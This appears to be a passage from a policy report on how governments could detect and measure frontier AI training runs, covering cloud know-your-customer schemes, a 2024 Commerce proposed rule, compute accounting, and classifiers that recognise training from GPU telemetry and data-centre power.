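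The order also gave agencies until 1 August to design a framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early. The framework is formally voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

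Access of this kind normally comes long after a crossing. If 100,000 H100s start a run on 1 April, they cross 10^26 on 30 April and finish at 5 × 10^26 on 24 August. If the developer then refines and tests the model and plans to give it to partners on 1 November, the 30-day period begins on 2 October, 155 days after the crossing and 39 days after the run ended. By then the developer may have been using the model internally for weeks. If a developer never plans an outside release, there is no release date to count back from. A developer may approach the government earlier, since the framework covers models "under development", but the order does not require this.

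The framework relies on access to the model, which is probably a better basis than a compute total for deciding how to release it safely. But this access gives officials no chance to check a developer's security before training starts or to ask questions during the run. A government that also wants to do these things needs a separate notice of training.

Congress may replace the state laws with a national standard. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists provisions in the act for model documentation, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, but none requiring notice of training runs.

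## Counting chip-hours at cloud providers and data centres

The EU's notifications and the quarterly reports that BIS planned both rely on the developer's own figures. When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider's billing records give a second set of figures. The provider meters chip-hours continuously, so it can calculate at any time the most compute the customer could have used for training. This lets it anticipate a possible threshold crossing even if the customer reports nothing.

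### From identity check to warning

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed adapting banks' know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud providers. These rules require banks to establish who their customers are and who owns them. Cloud providers would have a similar duty, but only for customers whose computing passes a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023.

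The provider first identifies the customer by collecting proof of incorporation, the names of directors and the identity of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It checks these details against government registries and asks in broad terms what the chips are for. Much of this can happen before training starts, because a customer who wants thousands of chips usually has to reserve them and negotiate with the provider's sales team.

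Once the chips are running, the provider converts chip-hours into operations:

upper bound on FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s per chip

The result is an upper bound because no chip runs faster than its peak. An H100 can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour at 16-bit precision, so a customer needs at least 27.8 million H100-hours to reach 10^26 operations.

Egan and Heim propose warnings when a customer reaches fractions of the threshold, such as 50% and 80%. If the provider has not completed the identity checks when the customer reaches 100%, it cuts off access. The provider also reports customers that fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Such a customer might be on an export blacklist, have unexplained funding or want far more compute than leading models need. A well-known developer doing a typical frontier training run could therefore cross the threshold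 without being reported to the government. To detect crossings, the scheme would also have to require providers to send their warnings to the regulator.

Suppose a customer starts using 20,000 H100s on 1 January and keeps them all busy. The table compares the provider's upper bound with the true total at 40% utilisation.

| Share of 10^26 FLOP | Upper bound reaches it | True total reaches it |
|---|---|---|
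| 50% | 29 January (day 29) | 14 March (day 73) |
| 80% | 16 February (day 47) | 26 April (day 116) |
| 100% | 27 February (day 58) | 25 May (day 145) |

The 50% warning comes nearly four months before the crossing, when the customer has actually used only 20% of the threshold compute. Larger clusters leave less time. With 100,000 H100s, the provider's bound reaches 50% on day 6 and the true total crosses the threshold on day 29. With a cluster the size of Colossus 2, the warning comes after about 12 hours and the crossing after 2.6 days, so the chip order is a much better trigger than the chip-hour count.

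A cautious provider would also have to allow for 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast. That would halve the times in the middle column.

Early warnings will include false alarms. A company that rents 2,000 H100s only to answer users' questions will reach an upper bound of 10^26 operations after 19 months. Egan and Heim note that even a developer's total use may be two to four times what goes into the final training run, because development involves repeated attempts. They expected few borderline cases, since most customers would use either far less than the threshold or far more. That was reasonable in 2023, but anyone who serves a popular model now also uses chips on a huge scale. A regulator would probably have to count over a fixed period, or by project, and treat a warning as a reason to ask the customer about its use.

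### The rule proposed in January 2024

The US government came close to requiring reports from cloud providers. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule published on 29 January, applied to American providers of "infrastructure as a service", which is rented computing on which customers run their own software. The proposal was based on two executive orders. The first, from January 2021, called for identity checks on foreign customers to make it harder for hackers to rent American servers. The second, Executive Order 14110, added reports on foreign customers' AI training.

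The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, reproduced in AGORA, would require cloud providers to report any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The proposal set no compute threshold and left the technical conditions to later rules. Providers would state the customer's identity and means of payment, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and how the customer's model weights would be protected.

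| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| From the provider to the department | 15 days after the transaction, or after the provider has "knowledge" of it |
| From a foreign reseller to the American provider | 15 days, on the same terms |
| From the provider to the department, for a reseller's customer | 30 days after the transaction |
| Answers to the department's further questions | 15 days after the request |

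The reporting period could start long before training did, because the definition of a transaction included proposed deals and the first example in the text was a signed agreement. If a customer signs on 1 March for a run that starts on 1 June, the department receives the report by 16 March, or by 31 March if the customer buys through a reseller. Under the proposal, if a customer changes plans and a small job grows, the job becomes reportable when the provider has reason to believe it will meet the technical conditions. In the 15 days that follow, 100,000 H100s can add 5.2 × 10^25 operations, so these reports could easily arrive after the job has crossed the threshold.

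The main gap was in whom the rule covered. It exempted accounts whose customer and beneficial owners were all American, so a provider would not have reported a run by an American developer. It also left out foreign providers that run their own chips abroad. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives China's Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese provider. At 40% utilisation, those chips could reach 10^26 operations in about three months. The proposed rule would not have applied unless the Japanese provider was reselling an American service.

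Comments on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024. The i2Coalition (2024), an industry group, objected that its scope was incoherent and that its definition of a provider ignored who actually has access to customer information. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. Now that Executive Order 14110 is no longer in force, the training reports would probably need a new legal basis, though the identity checks rest on the 2021 order. In May 2026 Tan still described cloud access as largely unregulated. Under the export rule that BIS issued in November 2026, exporters are expected to keep records of foreign data centres' KYC checks, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This is a condition on selling chips and does not create a duty to report training.

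### What a bill leaves out

A customer billed for 9.6 million chip-hours could have spent 20 days training a model on 20,000 chips, or used the same chips for the same time to answer users' questions. Providers generally promise not to look at customers' code or data, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to do so. But they know how the customer asked for the chips to be networked and how long it kept them. Egan and Heim suggest starting from this information because training and serving users tend to differ in both respects. Classifiers that use readings such as power draw and network traffic may provide further evidence.

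The bill also covers only one provider, so a developer could divide a training run among several and none of them would see a total above the threshold. Some bank customers have done something similar with cash. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by breaking up large sums, which is known as "structuring" and is now a crime.

How serious this is depends first on how many providers could take part. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that a developer would need more than ten providers to stay under the threshold, and that it would be hard to find that many with enough capacity, and harder still to do so unnoticed. That argument is persuasive for a run far above the threshold but much less so for one only slightly above it.

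Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, reach a similarly optimistic conclusion by analysing the ways a developer might divide or disguise a run. They did not test detection on real cloud data. Their conclusion depends on the assumptions that fewer than ten or so providers can host frontier training, that providers verify their customers, and that they report large jobs to one another or to a central body. They accept false alarms in order to miss fewer real runs. They aim to force an evader to train so slowly, over three years or more, that the model is out of date when it is finished, and do not claim that detection would make secret training impossible.

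They identify one case in which their approach would fail: if developers learn to train frontier models in separate parts that exchange almost no data. They had seen this only at much smaller scales. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, takes the possibility seriously enough to recommend other safeguards alongside monitoring, including chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

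The approach also depends on each provider recognising training on its own chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that the defence against split runs fails if customers can disguise their training. A customer's identity may therefore be as useful a clue as their computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that a game-theoretic study by the research organisation RAND recommends pairing methods that measure compute with others that do not depend on a compute threshold, such as know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

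### Pooling the records

Adding up a run split across providers requires combining their records, including those for jobs below the threshold. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends monitoring such jobs partly for this reason.

Providers compete with one another, so American antitrust law may restrict what they can share. Egan and Heim think careful design or new legislation could solve this. They note that US authorities have said properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Private set intersection would also help, because it lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers send customer identifiers instead of names to a central body. They consider the technical side easy and expect the main difficulty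 to be getting the United States, the EU and China to cooperate.

Pooling providers' totals could be quick because the meters already run continuously. If each provider sent the previous day's totals every day, the central body would receive a record of each chip-hour within about two days. With monthly files due five days after the month ends, the lag would average 20 days and reach 35 at worst. It would take longer to establish that customers with different names belong to the same group, because shell companies can hide the connection.

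Inspecting chips avoids part of this problem. Shavit proves that a developer cannot lower its chance of being caught by spreading a run over more chips, if the inspections are based on saved snapshots of the model. The run takes the same total chip-time, so it leaves the same number of snapshots, and spreading them over more chips makes inspectors more likely to pick a chip holding one. But this works only if all the chips are open to inspection, whoever owns them.

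### Making every chip-hour add up

While a KYC scheme counts what each customer used, compute accounting covers a whole data centre. The operator has to show what every chip-hour was used for, so that none are left over for an undeclared training run. Baker and colleagues describe compute accounting as a way for states to verify an international agreement, but a national regulator could use the same method.

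The operator keeps a register of its large jobs, recording which chips each job used, for how long, and with what code and data. For a training run, it also saves snapshots of the model at intervals and notes which data the model processed between them. The operator can at first give inspectors only a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file later.

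Inspectors then choose parts of the register at random and repeat the work. Starting from one snapshot and using the recorded data, they should reach the next snapshot, apart from small differences that arise when many chips calculate in parallel. They also learn how many chip-hours the work needs.

Finally, the inspectors compare the register with the data centre's total capacity. Here is an invented balance for 100,000 H100s over 30 days:

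| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Answering users' requests | 45 |
| Declared training run | 18 |
| Smaller experiments | 4 |
| Idle or under repair | 2 |
| Unaccounted for | 3 |
| **Total** | **72** |

Inspectors need this comparison because repeating declared jobs can show only that those jobs were genuine. A secret run would not be in the register, but the chip-hours it used would be missing from the balance. The operator could try to account for the missing chip-hours by claiming that answering users took 48 million instead of 45 million, but inspectors would detect this by repeating a sample of that work.

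The missing 3 million chip-hours are only 4% of the total. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for 4.3 × 10^24 operations a month. A training run hidden in a gap of that size could pass the EU's threshold within three months, but would need almost two years to reach 10^26 operations. At Colossus 2, the same 4% would be about 46,000 chips, which could reach 10^26 in two months. An accounting system accurate enough for one site and threshold may therefore not be accurate enough for another.

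### How fast the accounting could run

The operator can enter each job in the register when it starts, and software can check the balance daily by comparing the entries with the meters, so a gap could show up within a day or two. Inspectors would want to see the gap persist before acting, because a single day's gap might be a fault or a late entry.

Repeating the work takes longer, but inspectors need few samples. Suppose that 5% of the declared chip-hours are false, that inspectors pick samples in proportion to chip-hours, and that repeating the work always exposes a false entry. The chance that n samples all miss is 0.95^n, so 45 samples give a 90% chance of finding at least one false entry. If only 1% is false, inspectors need 230 samples for the same chance. If each sample takes 1,000 chip-hours, a separate cluster of 500 equally fast chips could repeat 45 samples in just under four days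 and 230 in about 19.

Those times assume equipment that does not yet exist. Inspectors need an independent measure of the total, because an operator who hides a run could also falsify the meter readings. Baker and colleagues suggest using sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, together with a small cluster that both sides can guard and trust. Engineers still have to design or identify suitable sensors, work out how much power and time a given job should take, and develop tests to detect code and data written to fool a partial re-run. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the system until there is substantial progress on such problems.

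Chips might eventually do the counting themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a design in which a second processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, monitors the instructions and data that pass in and out. It could count operations reliably and without duplication, which would help prove that a chip did nothing beyond its declared work. The count would be available almost immediately. But the designers think achieving a high standard of physical security could take several years, and chips already in use would not have it.

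### Privacy, secrecy and developers with their own data centres

Customers may object to being monitored by a provider they pay for computing. This objection is fairly weak for chip-hour counting, because the provider already has the figures and does not need to open any files. It is stronger when a regulator wants to know what the chips were doing. Egan and Heim warn that requirements seriously affecting privacy would provoke the industry and could drive customers to countries with looser rules.

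Compute accounting requires access to much more sensitive information, since training code and model weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Inspectors can re-run the computations inside the guarded cluster and take away only the result. Baker and colleagues still acknowledge that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power, and they would limit it to uses involving thousands of chips for several months.

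Providers also have little commercial reason to scrutinise their largest customers. Banks were in the same position, and for more than a decade after 1972 they largely ignored American reporting rules that regulators did not enforce. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. A cloud scheme would need similar enforcement, and Tan notes that BIS is already stretched by its work on physical chips.

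Many of the largest training runs never appear on a cloud bill because the developer owns the data centre. This is the most damaging objection to relying on billing records, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists it as a main limitation. Egan and Heim suggested extending the duty to companies that use their own chips, which they thought would probably require new legal authority. Such a company has the data, since its engineers have to schedule jobs and know which chips are busy. But it would be reporting on itself, and the regulator would lose the independent record that a cloud provider offers. Outside sensors and re-running could restore some of that independence. For now, independent checks on these sites depend mainly on inspections, whistleblowers and what outsiders can observe.

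## Recognising training from chip telemetry and power meters

Training leaves physical traces in chips' telemetry (the readings they report about their own state) and in their power draw, which a count of chip-hours does not capture. An overseer who could recognise training from these traces would know within minutes or hours that a run was under way, without seeing any code or data.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no published study had measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms. Two experiments later that year produced error rates, one using counters inside the chip and the other using a simulated meter on a whole building's power supply.

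### Nine counters, read once a second

A chip answers a user's question by passing data forward through a model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, and then an update to the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs about three times as much computation per token as answering. Training also uses memory and the links between chips in a different pattern.

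In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari tested whether the readings Nvidia chips already supply are enough to recognise training. Their software read nine counters once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates of data transfer to and from the host computer.

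They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, nearly half of them disguised as other work. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included physics simulation, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

The classifier is a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees that each run a series of yes-or-no tests and then vote. It takes a window of readings, normally 30 seconds long, which the software reduces to 166 statistics such as averages, variability and how regularly the power rises and falls. The classifier needs to measure change over time. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training workloads (35%) had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training, so a rule based on that ratio alone would have flagged them as training.

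On runs held back from the classifier's own training, the results were:

| Measure (30-second windows) | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: windows classified correctly | 98.2% |
| Recall: training windows recognised | 98.9% |
| False-positive rate: other windows flagged as training | 3.06% |
| Precision: flagged windows that really were training | 97.4% |

Accuracy was still 98.15% with five-second windows, so speed is not the problem here.

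Unfamiliar hardware reduced accuracy very little if the classifier had been trained on a variety of chips. Rahman and Tajdari tested each of nine GPU models with a classifier trained on the other eight, using undisguised workloads. Accuracy was 100% for every model except the B200, where it was above 99%. A classifier trained on a single consumer chip did far worse, often misclassifying more than half the windows from a data-centre chip.

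Disguised training was harder to recognise. Over five rounds, the researchers devised new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. When they tested it on disguises it had not been trained on, it recognised an average of 92% across twenty families of disguises. The weakest results, 43% to 87%, came in the last round, which assumed an evader who had studied the previous classifier's inner workings. The classifier recognised all of those disguises after training on examples of them, but a real evader would not provide examples to train on.

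Disguised training spread over several chips was easier to catch, at 99.6% or better, because the traffic between chips gives further clues. That is encouraging for detecting frontier runs, which use thousands of chips, but the largest machine in the study had only eight, and nobody has yet tested the classifier on a cluster of many servers.

### False alarms among 100,000 chips

Suppose a fleet of 100,000 chips spends a day answering users' questions and none of them is training. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, the classifier flags 3,060 chips in every 30-second window. There are 2,880 windows in a day, so it raises about 8.8 million false flags a day.

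If 1,000 of the chips are training, the classifier flags 989 of them and 3,029 of the others, so its precision (the share of flagged chips that are training) is about 25%. Precision was 97.4% in the experiment because more than half the runs were training.

An overseer could require a higher probability from the classifier before flagging a chip, but would then miss more training. Combining windows works better, since each chip supplies 120 an hour. If errors are random, the classifier would flag about four of those windows for a chip that isn't training and about 119 for one that is. For a chip whose training is disguised, it would flag about 52, even at the lowest detection rate of 43%. An alarm set at 30 flags an hour would easily separate chips that are training from those that aren't.

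Combining chips helps in the same way. A large run occupies thousands of chips at once, and the network layout shows which chips can work together. In a group of 1,000, random errors would flag about 31 chips at any moment, while a shared training job would flag nearly all of them.

Many of the classifier's errors are probably not random. A workload that resembles training will tend to do so in every window and on every chip that runs it. If 3% of the fleet runs such a workload, the classifier flags the same chips all day, and averaging does not clear them. The published false-positive rate is an average over windows, so it doesn't show how much the errors cluster. For persistent alarms, the overseer has to ask the operator what the job is and check the answer, for instance through compute accounting. Keeping a record of the false alarms already explained would at least avoid investigating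 the same job twice.

In a later experiment, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested a monitor that reads a chip's electric current and raises an alarm only when three of five successive windows look wrong. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but the calculation shows how a rule that works for one chip can produce too many false alarms across a fleet.

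### Readings the operator cannot alter

A cloud customer normally cannot falsify the counters, because the provider controls the machine that the customer's software runs on. Telemetry therefore suits a provider that wants to know whether a large job is training. But a company running its own data centre controls all the software and could send an overseer invented readings or replay old ones.

Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware would prevent this. The hardware would have to protect the counters from tampering, sign the readings before they leave the chip and confirm that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that no such protection exists yet for this purpose.

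The alternative is for the overseer to use its own instrument outside the chip. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests on a desktop computer, even a household smart plug provided extra information. Some disguises that altered the GPU's readings made the rest of the computer work harder, raising its power draw to between 180 and 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took about 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Using these recordings, a random forest classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data.

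The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the processor's current when the chip updated the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so the processor does less work. Almost all the useful signal was below 20 kHz. When the researchers reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, accuracy was still about 95%, which suggests that a cheaper probe would be enough.

They also made 680 recordings of training disguised with four strategies. They tested the classifier on each strategy after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the strategies but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that checked for the dip raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% in the four models for which they measured the slowdown.

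The board probe is thus about as accurate as the built-in counters, and its readings are much harder to falsify. It requires physical access, and probably a continuous presence on site. An overseer might not need a probe on every chip. If a run uses half the chips in a building, ten probes placed at random have only a 0.1% chance of all missing the run. This works only if the operator cannot learn which chips have probes, and that would be hard to ensure in the operator's own building.

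In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson trained a monitor only on recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. In the main test it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, although it had learned from no examples of training. But an alarm shows only that the chip is doing something undeclared, which may not be training. The monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI work.

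The monitor's reliability depends on its recordings of permitted work. If they omit a permitted task, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the chip performs it, so inspectors soon notice. But if they include training, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made, spread them over several days and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training. Kimpson used one chip and a 168-million-parameter model, while a commercial operator would have many more permitted tasks to record.

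### The rhythm in a building's power supply

One meter on the building's power supply could replace thousands of probes if training is still recognisable in its readings. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for a rhythm in power use caused by how large training runs work.

In synchronous training, all the chips go through each step together, calculating for perhaps a second and then pausing to exchange results. During the pause, an H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026). Because thousands of chips pause at once, the whole building's power demand rises and falls with them. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates the swing for 100,000 H100s at 66.7 megawatts.

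Electricity companies already see such swings. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the American utility Dominion found a cycle of about 0.40 hertz, or one every 2.5 seconds, in a year of records and at first mistook it for a grid stability problem. Inference normally has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive at irregular times and the serving software constantly regroups them.

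The training rhythm also varies. Each step takes as long as its slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested link delays the whole run. Such faults can cut speed by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency therefore misses many realistic runs. In the simulations, it detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 23% when the rhythm typically wandered by 0.4 Hz.

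Kimpson and colleagues follow the rhythm as it moves, with a method borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. The tracker works in four steps:

1. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. It gives each frequency a contrast, the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that frame. A frequency 20 times as strong as the median has a contrast of 3.
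4. It picks one frequency per frame so that the resulting path has the highest possible score.

The score is

score = (sum of contrasts along the path − steps moved between frequencies) / number of frames

A path loses one point each time it moves to the next frequency, so it can follow a strong rhythm that changes frequency but gains little by jumping between random peaks. The Viterbi algorithm, which gives the tracker its name, finds the best of about 10^49 possible paths without trying them all. At each frame, it keeps only the best path leading to each of the 23 frequencies.

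The researchers set the alarm to go off in 1% of five-minute windows without a large training run. The tracker then detected every undisguised run when the drift was 0.4 Hz or less, and 96% at the largest drift they tried, 1.5 Hz. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A meter that filters out fast variation before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second. Both rates are far below the board probe's 10 million, but a billing meter that averages over several minutes would be useless.

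### A day of watching

A false-alarm rate of 1% per window means about three false alarms a day at every building, so here too the overseer has to combine windows. Kimpson and colleagues keep a running total that starts at 1 and multiply it by a number for each new window. The number is

1 / (2√p)

where p is the share of training-free windows that score at least as high. A score that only 1% of such windows reach multiplies the total by 5, and a middling one multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000. Two windows that outscore all 5,000 training-free windows used for comparison are enough, so an obvious run could set it off within ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test gave three false alarms.

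The researchers also tested eight general concealment strategies. Only one seriously weakened the tracker, and its strongest form escaped detection in 73% of five-minute windows. The running total still caught 44% of those runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining 13% would have escaped detection however long the test continued.

Concealment of this kind makes training less efficient. In a small trial with a model of 30 million parameters, the strongest form increased the compute needed to reach the same performance by 93%, or by 81% after the researchers retuned the training settings. Another form increased it by 267%, and the test still detected every such run within six hours. It is unknown whether the increase is as large at frontier scale. If the 93% held, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 1.9 × 10^26 and occupy 100,000 H100s for 56 days instead of 29. A commercial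 developer would find that hard to justify, but a government that badly wanted the model might accept it.

### Where the rhythm can mislead

All these detection rates come from simulated power traces. Measurements from whole data centres are proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues adapted a model of training power from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). That model draws on published measurements and on grid reports of oscillations near 1 Hz. The inference model is their own, and they have not checked it against real traces. The false-alarm rate is especially uncertain, because a real building's background power use may look quite different from the simulation. An overseer would have to set the alarm using records from that building, taken when it was known not to be running training.

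Other loads can have the same power rhythm as training. In a further simulation, the researchers tested three classifiers on five such loads, including a repetitive non-AI calculation, inference requests arriving in regular bursts, and a circuit that regulates a chip's power. Every classifier flagged every load as training in at least 97% of recordings. More elaborate software cannot fix this, because the meter records only power, which is nearly the same in each case. An overseer could catalogue such loads for each building, as gravitational-wave researchers do for interference from their own equipment.

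The search range of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz may also be too narrow. It covers steps lasting 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, whereas *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* reports measured swings from once a second to once every tens of seconds. Some large runs would therefore fall outside the range. It could be extended to lower frequencies, but this requires longer frames, which would make the tracker slower to follow changes.

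Asynchronous training is harder to detect because its chips do not pause together. In one simulated example, detection ranged from 47% to 100% depending on the classifier. If frontier developers adopted it for ordinary engineering reasons, power meters would be much less useful.

A more immediate problem is that grid operators want data centers to remove this rhythm. Large swings in power demand can damage generators and other equipment, and the utility Southern Company now limits swings between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 megawatts, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* The main component of the swing from 100,000 H100s would be about 25 megawatts, so a site of that size would have to smooth its demand. Moderate smoothing may have little effect on detection. In the simulations, a filter that removed half the swing near the training frequency lowered the tracker's detection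 rate by at most two percentage points, while removing 90% or more could roughly halve it.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software eliminated the training pulses from a very large cluster. Where batteries do the smoothing, the overseer can measure the unsmoothed power draw by placing a meter between the batteries and the chips. If the batteries are inside each rack, as in *EasyRider*, this requires many meters instead of one. Overseers who want this signal should probably negotiate meter positions before operators install the smoothing equipment.

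### From recognising training to counting operations

Neither experiment measures cumulative FLOP. A classifier can show that 60,000 chips are training, but a legal threshold applies to the total FLOP used to train one model. The chips might be training one model or twenty, and a run might be in its first week or its fifth.

Recognising training does make the chip-hour count more useful. Suppose a provider's 100,000 H100s are busy for 20 days, with 60,000 training and the rest answering users. Counting every chip-hour gives an upper bound of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP on training compute. Counting only the chip-hours classified as training lowers the bound to 1.04 × 10^26, and at 40% utilisation the training would actually have used 4.1 × 10^25. Classification errors matter much less here than for alarms, because the classifier would miss about 660 training chips and wrongly include about 1,220 others,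 making the count only about 1% too high.

The larger uncertainty is how much arithmetic the chips did during those hours. The counter for how busy the processor is does not settle this, because a chip can be busy without performing many operations. Energy might seem a better guide, since every operation costs some:

FLOP = metered energy × share that reaches the chips / energy per operation

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives an H100's power as 700 watts and the efficiency of the power supply chain as 90%. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation takes 694 hours. If the chips run at full power throughout, they use 49 gigawatt-hours (GWh) and the meter records 54 GWh. The meter would record 43 GWh at 50% utilisation and 72 GWh at 30%.

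An overseer has to estimate the number of operations from a meter reading. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports how much energy Nvidia's older A100 used per operation. In 16-bit arithmetic, an operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. Across all the number formats tested, the range was 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules. The table shows how many operations a reading of 50 GWh could represent if all of that energy went to one training run.

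| What the overseer knows | Energy per operation (picojoules) | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at full power, 30–50% utilisation | 1.4–2.3 | 6.9 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| A100s, 16-bit arithmetic | 1.10–2.19 | 7.4 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| A100s, number format unknown | 0.786–19.5 | 8 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^26 operations |

Even in the first two rows, the same reading could come from a run that has crossed 10^26 operations or from one that is still weeks away. In the last row, the run could be below the EU threshold or at more than double the US one. Cooling, networking and other jobs in the building widen the range further. So do operations that a chip repeats after a fault, because they add to the meter reading but don't count toward the legal threshold.

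Recognising training is harder when the operator wants to mislead the overseer. Kimpson and colleagues asked how much hidden computation an overseer with a perfect power meter could fail to rule out when the operator has declared its other work and the overseer has confirmed that work's number format. They express the answer as a fraction of the machine's peak speed in the declared format. Their experiments on A100s demonstrated at least 0.41, and their theoretical upper limit was 1.16. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster format than the declared one. If the hidden work has to use the 16-bit arithmetic usual for training, the limit falls to 0.66.

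Further checks reduce it to 0.059. The most valuable check is to repeat the declared work on the overseer's own hardware and measure the energy used. That comparison is reliable only if the overseer knows the clock speed of the operator's chips during the work, which no deployable method can yet establish from outside. If 0.059 held for a whole site, which the researchers do not claim, 100,000 H100s could still hide 10^25 operations in 20 days and 10^26 in about 196. Overseers can use energy measurements to detect a wildly wrong declared total, but not to determine when a site crossed a compute threshold.

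Counting the operations inside the chip would avoid the conversion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that H100s already have counters for floating-point operations, but they were designed for debugging, and software can access them through the chip's firmware. A regulator could use them fairly soon with cooperative cloud providers. Monitoring a developer that might cheat would require secure metering, which the paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop, with another four years before enough chips have it.

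## Epoch AI's public estimates of chips, data centres and training runs

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips exist, where some of them are and how much compute went into particular models. Unlike methods that rely on notifications, cloud bills or power meters, its work doesn't depend on anyone with inside access. It uses company accounts, satellite images and whatever developers publish. Its data are free to download, so they are a good guide to how much any outsider can learn and how long after the fact.

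### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company but does not regularly publish how many. It does publish its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI converts that revenue into chips in four steps:

1. It takes Nvidia's revenue from "compute", which covers AI chips and servers but not networking equipment, and removes a few per cent for software and cloud services.
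2. It divides the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives told investors about each product.
3. It divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price, drawn from press reports and analysts.
4. It redistributes the chips over calendar quarters, because Nvidia's financial year ends in late January.

Nvidia's compute revenue was $33.8 billion in the fiscal quarter from 28 April to 27 July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. About $650 million of it came from the H20, a chip weakened to satisfy export rules, which Nvidia sold only outside China that quarter. If 97% of the revenue came from hardware, that leaves $32.8 billion to divide.

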